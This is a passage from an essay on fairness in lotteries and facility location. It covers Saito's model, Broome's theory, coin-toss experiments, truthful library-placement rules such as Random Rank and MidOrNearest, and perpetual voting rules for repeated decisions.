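½ [1 − (1 − δ)(α + β)].

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.8. Keeping the ticket is then worth 0.2 to him. If he cared only about results, the toss would be worth −0.4, because he would feel guilty if he won and envious if he lost. So he offers to toss only if he puts enough weight on equal chances in themselves, which here means a δ above 2/3.

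If envy is stronger than guilt, as Saito assumes, the toss is attractive only if β is also at least 1/2, whatever the value of δ. This is the threshold at which the person choosing would split a cash prize evenly, so only people who would share cash would toss for a prize that can't be divided.

Saito cites an experiment by Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni in which 60 people could take one euro, give it to the Red Cross, or have one of the two picked at random with equal probability. A quarter of them chose to randomise. If δ were zero, as in some earlier models, this choice would be hard to explain, because a person who judged only by results would never prefer the random option to both of the others.

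The model also gives a way to measure δ. We ask the person what payoff c, given to everybody, would be exactly as good as an even gamble between being 1 ahead of someone and 1 behind. Then δ = 1 + 2c/(α + β). If α = 1, β = 0.8 and δ = 2/3, then c = −0.3, so the brother would accept a certain loss of 0.3 for everybody to avoid a gamble that is fair beforehand.

### When there is something in between

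The second premise of the defence is plausible for kidneys and football tickets because there is no middle outcome. But a library can be built between the two groups, so a lottery over its location has to be better than a compromise, not just better than favouring one side.

Under Saito's dominance axiom, an option that is at least as good as another when judged both before and after the draw must be at least as good overall. If one person lives at each end of the road and distance counts as a negative payoff, a library at the midpoint gives each of them a certain payoff of −0.5. A coin toss between the ends gives the same expected payoff, but it adds envy or guilt after the draw. With α = 1, β = 0.8 and δ = 2/3, the toss is as bad as both people travelling 0.8 for certain.

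The ranking is the same for the ten-person road. Random Rank and a library at 0.4 tie before the draw, but afterwards the gap between the two groups is 1 under Random Rank and only 0.2 with the library. Anyone who feels any envy or guilt, and gives results any weight, prefers the library at 0.4.

Broome's theory supports the same conclusion. The theory treats a lottery as a surrogate for use when claims cannot be satisfied equally. But the claim to a nearby library comes in degrees, and placing the library at 0.5 satisfies everyone's claim to the same degree, so no surrogate is necessary.

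If fairness depends only on how well people's claims are satisfied relative to each other's, this theory has the odd consequence that giving everyone nothing is perfectly fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome accepting this, even if the candidates get very little of the good, "or indeed none at all". A doctor who threw the kidney away would therefore be fairer than one who tossed a coin for it. The paper defends the theory by arguing that fairness is just one of the things that matter, so we sometimes ought to do what is unfair. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, finds this view of fairness too narrow and argues that there are problems with denying that fairness itself requires the satisfaction of claims.

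On Broome's view, a lottery for a kidney is not perfectly fair. It removes some of the unfairness, but it still satisfies only one patient's claim. So someone can think that the lottery is the best thing to do and still think that its result leaves grounds for complaint.

The town could answer that it can't really choose the compromise, because residents would exaggerate if it promised to build at the average. This is a serious answer, but it defends the draw as a way to prevent lying, since the good isn't indivisible, and honest residents bear the burden of the draw because of what others might have reported. The town can also prevent lying without a draw. On the ten-person road, the Uniform Phantom rule builds at 0.4 and nobody can gain by lying. The town needs a draw only if it also insists on exact proportionality between groups at any two points, and even then it can build at the average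 half the time if it accepts truthfulness in expectation. Anyone who defends Random Rank therefore has to explain why universal truthfulness and this kind of proportionality justify building the library at one end of the road, and the fact that everyone had a fair chance doesn't explain that.

### Complaints after the draw

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. He argues that his mother said tossing a coin was better than giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she agreed each time, nobody would ever get the treat. Machina answers that Benjamin has already had his chance. The mother's preference was for the whole procedure, and giving Abigail the treat after a toss is not the same as giving it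 to her without one.

This answer works against a request for a second draw, but less well against residents who lose a draw for the library and ask the town to build at 0.4 after all. They are asking for a compromise that was available from the start, not for another chance. A better reply to them is that if people knew the town would move the library towards the average after a lopsided draw, they would exaggerate their positions beforehand. The rule is truthful only because the town will not revise the result, however unfair it looks.

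In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (2020), Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues report an experiment in which the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair ex ante when asked before the uncertainty was resolved, then switch to the option that was fair ex post when asked afterwards. They consider two explanations. Perhaps people care about outcomes and are inconsistent over time, like a dieter who orders dessert. Or perhaps they follow a rule, such as "treat people equally given what you know now", which leads to different choices at different times without any change of mind. To test these, they asked people to plan for each contingency and offered them the chance to commit themselves. The findings favour the second explanation, as the most common attitude was a preference, consistent over time, for applying a naive rule of this kind.

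These reversals are a problem for a town that plans to hold one draw. Many residents who vote for a lottery, possibly including some who win, may want to overturn its result.

It is also unclear how long a fair chance settles a claim. Suppose that two patients toss a coin for a kidney, and before the operation a third arrives with an equally strong claim. If the toss settled the loser's claim for good, the doctor should toss again between the winner and the newcomer. The newcomer then has a one-in-two chance, but each original patient had only a one-in-four chance, because they had to win twice. A fresh draw among all three would give each a one-in-three chance, but the loser can take part only if the first toss did not settle their claim for good.

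Critics challenged the US draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because officials had apparently not mixed the lots completely, and the birth dates came out in clusters that thorough mixing would have made extremely unlikely. *Let them Eat Chances* (Wasserman 1996) opens with this case. Nobody seems to have suspected that the flaw was deliberate. If a fair lottery must give everyone an equal chance, the poor mixing was unfair to the men whose dates had worse odds. But the draft was fair if a lottery only has to be impossible to manipulate, since no one knew beforehand which dates those were.

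The second view explains much of what people like about lotteries, but it gives the losers less. On the ten-person road, the impartiality of the draw explains to the losers why others won instead of them, but not why anybody has to travel the whole way.

### Experiments with coin tosses

Even where no compromise exists, people often dislike deciding by lot. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the main scenario, a car accident leaves a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man in critical condition, and the hospital has one free intensive care unit. The man caused the accident, but he has more years ahead of him. Some participants judged whether there were stronger reasons to save one of the two or equally strong reasons to save either. Others chose whether to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin.

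| Decision | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save after the accident | 59% | 17% |
| Whom to save, when asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap is large when lives are at stake, too small to be statistically significant for the article, and absent for an evening out. Different groups answered the two questions, so the table doesn't show how many individuals were inconsistent. But most people in the first column seem to have accepted the premise about equal claims, and most in the second rejected what is supposed to follow from it.

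Keren and Teigen tried several ways to make the coin more acceptable:

- They gave the hospital a second, older unit, so that the person who lost the toss would still have a 40% chance of survival, against 80% in the new one. This made no difference. The coin got 29% of the choices, against 31% with a single unit.
- They stressed that the two doctors were at an impasse, which raised the coin's share from 23% to 48%.
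- They replaced the victims with two middle-aged women, to remove any reason for choosing between them. People who saw only this version rated the coin 3.0 out of 10 for acceptability, about the same as in the original. People who had seen the original first gave it 5.5.
- They told participants that the doctor was distantly related to one of two kidney patients. The coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5.

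The last result supports the view that lots are mainly a protection against bias. Changing the wording also had a striking effect. Only 30% of participants would toss a coin, but 67% would "use a random device" and 78% would give both victims an equal chance, although these are the same or nearly the same procedure. People seem to accept equal chances in principle but dislike what they would have to do to provide them.

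The paper's subtitle calls coin tosses "inappropriate but fair", but participants thought the coin was fair only as a way of choosing at random, and did not think it was fair to decide between the accident victims at random. When they ranked four random methods, including drawing a name and letting a nurse decide, 39% ranked the coin first for fairness, more than for any other method. But when they rated the fairness of tossing a coin for the accident victims, they gave it 2.8 out of 10, about the same as its rating for acceptability.

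Institutions often share this dislike of deciding by chance. The Michigan Supreme Court reprimanded a judge for tossing a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas, and a New York judge was censured for using one to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days. After Italy beat the Soviet Union on a coin toss in the semi-final of the 1968 European football championship, the organisers replaced the toss with penalty kicks. A shoot-out is also unpredictable, but the players decide it. Saunders compares lotteries with such contests of skill, which may count as lotteries in a broader sense. In Brighton and Hove, in England, the public protested when the authorities began to allocate school places by lot.

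The closest evidence to the library problem is a Swiss survey by Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), which Keren and Teigen describe. A large representative sample rated different ways of deciding where to put nuclear waste, and only 26% found a lottery acceptable. Respondents preferred negotiation, the existing procedure (which needs parliament's approval) and a decision by foreign experts. Lam and colleagues recommend drawing lots between the two ends of the road for facilities like a waste repository.

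## Choosing a rule when there will be only one draw

A council has to choose its rule before it knows where people live, and it will use that rule only once to place a library. The tables below apply seven rules to two roads. The ten-person road has six people at 0 and four at 1, and the three-person road has two people at 0 and one at 1/3. All the rules except MidOrNearest have appeared under these names before.

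The ten-person road:

| Rule | Where it builds | Expected distance from 0 and from 1 | Longest possible trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| MidOrNearest | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uniform Phantom | 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Random Rank | 0 (60%), 1 (40%) | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 |
| Average or Random Rank, p = 1/2 | 0 (30%), 0.4 (50%), 1 (20%) | 0.4 and 0.6 | 1 |
| Left-Right | 0 (50%), 1 (50%) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
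| Left-Right-Middle | 0 (25%), 0.5 (50%), 1 (25%) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The three-person road, where the longest possible trip is 1/3 under all seven rules:

| Rule | Where it builds | Expected distance from 0 and from 1/3 | Chance that the pair travels 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 and 1/3 | 0 |
| MidOrNearest | 1/3 | 1/3 and 0 | 1 |
| Uniform Phantom | 1/3 | 1/3 and 0 | 1 |
| Random Rank | 0 (2/3), 1/3 (1/3) | 1/9 and 2/9 | 1/3 |
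| Average or Random Rank, p = 1/2 | 0 (1/3), 1/9 (1/2), 1/3 (1/6) | 1/9 and 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Left-Right | 0 (1/2), 1/3 (1/2) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Left-Right-Middle | 0 (1/4), 1/6 (1/2), 1/3 (1/4) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1/4 |

On the ten-person road, two deterministic rules do better than all the lotteries. Uniform Phantom gives both groups the same expected distances as Random Rank, and MidOrNearest gives them the same as Left-Right, but nobody travels the whole road under Uniform Phantom or MidOrNearest. Each rule is therefore as good as its matching lottery for people who care only about expected distance, and better for anyone who dislikes risk. The median does badly because it makes the four people at 1 travel the whole way for certain, while every lottery in the table gives them some chance of a closer library.

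On the three-person road, the same two rules build at the lone person's home every time. The pair travels three times its expected distance under Random Rank. The three people travel 2/3 in total, compared with an expected 4/9 under Random Rank and 1/3 under the median.

The council can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the ends of the scale carefully. If the map shows that nobody can live beyond 1/3, the council can treat the road as running from 0 to 1/3. The library then goes at 1/9 under Uniform Phantom and at 1/6 under MidOrNearest. The ends have to come from the map, because if the outermost reports set them, MidOrNearest becomes the midpoint rule and one person can move the library by exaggerating.

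### MidOrNearest

MidOrNearest builds at the middle of the road if people live on both sides of the middle, and otherwise at the home nearest to it. It is the phantom rule with every phantom at 0.5, so it is truthful.

Under this rule nobody travels more than half the length of the road. If the library is at 0.5, every point on the road is within 0.5 of it. If everyone lives to the left of 0.5, the library goes to the rightmost home, so everyone lives between 0 and the library and travels less than 0.5. If everyone lives to the right of 0.5, the library goes to the leftmost home and the same argument applies. No rule can guarantee a smaller maximum, because when people live at both 0 and 1, at least one of them must travel 0.5 or more.

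MidOrNearest is the only efficient, anonymous and truthful rule without chance that meets this limit. When some people live at 0 and the rest at 1, such a rule builds at one of its phantoms, and the sizes of the two groups determine which one. The limit allows only 0.5 in these cases, so every phantom must be at 0.5. A universally truthful lottery that kept to the limit in every draw would therefore always use MidOrNearest, and its outcome would not be random.

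Walsh's *Approximate Mechanism Design for Facility Location with Multiple Objectives* compares rules by the benefit of the worst-off person, where a person's benefit is 1 minus their distance from the library. Suppose one person lives at 0.5 and another at 1. MidOrNearest builds at 0.5, which gives the second person a benefit of 0.5, while building at 0.75 would give both people 0.75. The best possible minimum benefit is therefore 3/2 times what the rule achieves. This is the worst case for MidOrNearest, and no truthful deterministic rule has a better worst case. The median's ratio is unbounded, because with one person at each end it builds at one end and leaves the other person with a benefit of zero.

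An even simpler rule is to build at 0.5 whatever people report. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Facility Location Game with Envy Ratio*, measure fairness by the largest ratio between any two people's benefits. Under this rule, that ratio is at most twice the lowest possible, and they prove that no truthful rule that doesn't use chance can guarantee a better bound. MidOrNearest meets the same bound, because everyone's benefit lies between 0.5 and 1. It is also better for residents, because when everyone lives on one side of the middle, it moves the library towards all of them.

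MidOrNearest ignores the size of the groups. If nine people live at 0 and one at 1, the library still goes to 0.5, and the nine travel 0.5 each instead of the 0.1 they would travel under Uniform Phantom. Aziz and colleagues distinguish two fair shares. Individual Fair Share requires that nobody travel more than 1 − 1/n, and MidOrNearest always satisfies it. Unanimous Fair Share requires that nobody in a group S living at one point travel more than 1 − |S|/n, which Uniform Phantom guarantees. MidOrNearest also meets this limit for groups of up to half the population, since their limit is 0.5 or higher, but it may not for a majority. On the ten-person road, the limit for the six is 0.4 and they travel 0.5. Uniform Phantom is the only truthful deterministic rule that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share for every population, so a council that chooses another such rule to lower the limit on the longest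 trip has to violate Unanimous Fair Share for some groups.

For ten people, the Uniform Phantom rule has phantoms at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the council moves the two leftmost to 0.25 and the two rightmost to 0.75, the rule is still truthful and still puts the library at 0.4 on the ten-person road. Nobody then travels more than 0.75, whereas under Uniform Phantom a lone person at one end could travel 0.9. The change is worse only for very large majorities. With nine people at 0 and one at 1, the library goes to 0.25 instead of 0.1.

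*Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* makes a similar change when there are two libraries. Building at the two outermost homes is truthful, but it can leave many people in the middle far from both libraries. The paper moves the libraries in to 1/4 and 3/4 when the outermost homes lie beyond those points, which improves the worst-case ratio on an equality measure based on the Gini index from about 1.21 to about 1.07. The paper advises designers generally to "censor extreme outcomes".

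### Drawing only the middle ranks

A council that likes Random Rank but worries that an outlier could win might restrict the draw. With ten people, it could draw only ranks 3 to 8, each with probability 1/6. Every fixed rank gives a truthful rule, so this lottery is universally truthful. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that fixed-rank rules also withstand groups who coordinate their lies, so a group would not gain by lying even if it knew the draw.

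Trimming works well when people are spread out. Suppose again that ten people live at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The trimmed lottery builds somewhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The longest trip is then at most 0.7 and averages 0.6, while under Random Rank it is at most 0.9 and averages 0.7. The expected total distance falls from 3.3 to about 2.8. If nine people live at 0.5 and one at 1, Random Rank builds the library at 1 a tenth of the time, and the trimmed lottery never does.

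On the ten-person road, the first six ranks belong to people at 0 and the last four to people at 1. Trimming leaves four ranks at 0 and two at 1, so the library goes to 0 with probability 2/3 and to 1 with probability 1/3. Every draw still lands on an end, and somebody still travels the whole road. The only change is that the smaller group's chance has fallen from 40% to 33%. Smaller minorities lose more:

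| People at 0 and at 1 | Chance of building at 1, Random Rank | Chance of building at 1, ranks 3 to 8 only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 and 4 | 40% | 33% |
| 7 and 3 | 30% | 17% |
| 8 and 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 10% | 0 |

The theorem that singles out Random Rank already implies such a loss, because every other universally truthful and anonymous lottery fails Strong Proportionality in some cases. Trimming more ranks increases the loss. If the council draws only ranks 5 and 6, the four people at 1 have no chance of getting their preferred outcome, and the lottery gives the same result as the median.

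Trimming fails on two clusters because it removes a fixed number of people from each end, however far apart everyone lives. If four people live at one end of the road, discarding two still leaves two there. Instead, the council has to limit where the library can go to shorten the longest trip. Random Rank amounts to a draw over phantom rules whose phantoms are all at 0 or 1. If the council moves these phantoms to 0.25 and 0.75, the library on the ten-person road goes to 0.25 with probability 0.6 and to 0.75 with probability 0.4. Nobody travels more than 0.75, and the rule is still universally truthful. The groups' expected distances become 0.45 and 0.55, so the rule is not quite proportional. Moving the phantoms all the way to 0.5 gives MidOrNearest.

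### What to settle before choosing

The choice of rule depends most on whether a compromise exists. All the advantages of the phantom rules on the ten-person road depend on building between the groups. If the town owns only two plots, one at each end, somebody travels the whole road under every rule. Even if a point between the groups is available, it may not be a compromise. If 0.4 is an empty field with no bus stop, both groups might prefer either end, and then distance along the road is the wrong measure of how well a site suits them.

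The council should then ask whether it can check what people report, because a truthful rule is valuable only when people could get away with lying. A town with a register of addresses can build at the average if it wants proportionality, or at the midpoint if it wants to make the longest trip as short as possible. It needs neither phantoms nor lots. Without a register, both rules reward exaggeration. Nobody keeps a register of the tax rate or room temperature people prefer, so the council has to rely on reports for such choices.

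If there is a compromise and the reports are private, the choice depends on how bad an outcome the council is willing to accept. A council that could not defend a library at the far end of town can rule out all four lotteries in the table, because each could put the library there. It can then choose between MidOrNearest, which limits everyone's trip to half the road, and Uniform Phantom, which gives larger groups more weight. A council that judges only by expected distance has no reason to rule out the lotteries, and on the three-person road it has a reason to prefer them.

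It also matters whether the same people will face a similar choice again, since the losers of one draw may win the next.

### Repeated draws

Suppose that the town holds the Random Rank draw every month to decide where a mobile library parks, and that everyone stays where they are. The four people at 1 win each draw with probability 0.4. After k independent draws, their share of the wins has an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of

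√(0.4 × 0.6 / k).

| Draws | Standard deviation of the four's share of wins | Chance that they have never won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.6% |
| 25 | 0.10 | about 3 in a million |

The four's share of wins is either 0 or 1 after one draw and usually between 0.3 and 0.5 after 25. If the draws are yearly, the share is slow to approach its proportional value. After five years, the four would have won no draws in one town in thirteen, and in about a third of towns they would have won fewer than two, their proportional share.

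The council can speed this up by putting ten tickets numbered 1 to 10 in a box and drawing one each month without replacement. After ten months it has used every rank once, so the library has been at 0 exactly six times and at 1 exactly four times. The chance that the four have won nothing after five draws falls from 7.8% with a fresh draw each month to 2.4%. No one gains by lying, because each month's rule still builds at a fixed rank and no report can affect which tickets remain.

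A single draw can sometimes settle two one-off decisions. Suppose the town also needs a clinic. A coin toss sends the library to one of the two outermost homes and the clinic to the other. If the outermost homes are at L and R, a person at x travels x − L to one and R − x to the other, which adds up to R − L wherever they live and however the coin falls. If people care equally about both trips, the result of the toss doesn't matter to them. Nobody can bring either building closer by lying. People in the middle lose out, because they would have preferred both buildings nearby.

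### Rules with memory

Voting theorists have studied what a group should do when it makes many decisions and no single one allows a compromise. In *Perpetual Voting* (2020), Lackner describes five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian food, so a weekly majority vote always chooses French, although going to Indian restaurants 40% of the time seems fairer. Perpetual voting rules solve this by keeping a record of past results and giving more weight to the votes of people who have done badly so far. In each round, people name the options they approve of, and the option with the most total weight wins.

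One such rule, Perpetual PAV, gives a person who has won w times a weight of 1/(w + 1). If the mobile library can park only at 0 or 1 and ties go to the larger group, the first five rounds on the ten-person road are:

| Round | Combined weight of the six at 0 | Combined weight of the four at 1 | Library goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
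| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

After ten rounds, the library has been at 0 six times and at 1 four times. The four people at 1 have never lost more than twice in a row, and because there is no draw, bad luck cannot give them a longer losing run.

No simple record provides all three properties that Lackner asks for: proportional results when preferences stay the same, a limit on how long anyone can go without a win, and results that do not change when someone adds an uncontroversial item to the agenda. Perpetual PAV has only the first. If the town adds a unanimous decision before the contest over the library, all ten people start that contest with a weight of 1/2. The six now win the first two rounds, and the four have to wait until the third. Perpetual Reset, which raises a person's weight by 1 after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win, limits losing streaks but is not proportional. With ten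 people, the longest possible losing streak is 17 rounds.

Some rules count only losses. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes these as giving each person a weight that depends on how often decisions have left them dissatisfied. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner and Maly (2021) proved that no such rule is proportional, even when preferences never change. They also proved that rules that count only wins, or only losses, cannot limit losing streaks, because the counts do not show when the wins or losses happened. Perpetual Consensus, a more complicated rule, has all three of Lackner's properties.

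Lackner also compared these rules with a lottery in 10,000 simulated histories. In each history, 20 voters in two groups of 6 and 14 made 20 decisions. The lottery drew a random order of voters in each round and let them narrow down the options in turn. Under the lottery, fewer voters received their proportional share of wins than under most of the rules with memory, and influence was less equal. Lackner concludes that lotteries are not a suitable alternative when the sequence of decisions is short.

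Memory gives people a new reason to lie, known as free-riding. Suppose three friends agree on where to eat this week but want three different places next week. If all are honest, Perpetual PAV leaves each with a weight of 1/2, and next week is a three-way tie. If one pretends to want somewhere else this week, the agreed restaurant still wins by two votes to one. The liar gets the restaurant they wanted, keeps a weight of 1, and chooses next week's restaurant alone. Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, give this example for a related rule. They also show that under a large class of rules with memory, including Perpetual PAV, nobody can gain in the current round by lying, so the temptation comes entirely from later rounds. It will be weak if people know little about later votes, but on a road where nobody moves they know a great deal.

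They found a rule without this weakness, called Serial Dictator, which involves no chance. No voter can gain by lying about their preferences, and a group that makes up 40% of the voters and agrees in every round gets at least 40% of the decisions, minus a fixed number that matters less as the rounds add up. Drawing numbered tickets without replacement has the same strength, because the town keeps a record of the ranks it has used and nobody can change that record by pretending to have lost.

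### When a single draw is worth holding

The case for a single draw is strongest when there is no compromise plot between the two ends. With plots only at 0 and 1, the longest trip is the whole road whichever plot the council chooses, so a lottery does not lengthen it. A lottery also gives the four people at 1 a chance of getting the nearer plot, which they would not have under a majority vote. Total distance rises modestly, from 4 to an expected 4.8 under Random Rank. If five people live at each end, the total is 5 for either plot, so a draw does not increase it.

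A single draw can also be worthwhile when the scale has no natural ends. MidOrNearest and Uniform Phantom both need someone to choose fixed points, and if residents disagree about how far the scale extends, that choice can decide the result, as it did on the three-person road. Among rules that use only the reports, one that always picks the same rank gives a smaller group either everything or nothing, while Random Rank gives each group a chance proportional to its size, wherever the groups live. This is a good reason to prefer Random Rank when a few people are clustered on a short stretch of a long road, because nobody has to travel far even after a bad draw.

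If the council does draw lots and a compromise location exists, it should usually choose a lottery that includes the compromise, such as the average-or-Random-Rank rule. Plain Random Rank is safer if many residents strongly dislike risk, because those residents could gain by exaggerating slightly under the average-or-Random-Rank rule.

The two lotteries also need different procedures. Under Random Rank, the council can draw the rank in public before anyone reports, and residents can check afterwards that it built at the home with that rank. Under the average-or-Random-Rank rule, the council has to collect every report before it draws, because anyone who knew that the average would be used would exaggerate.
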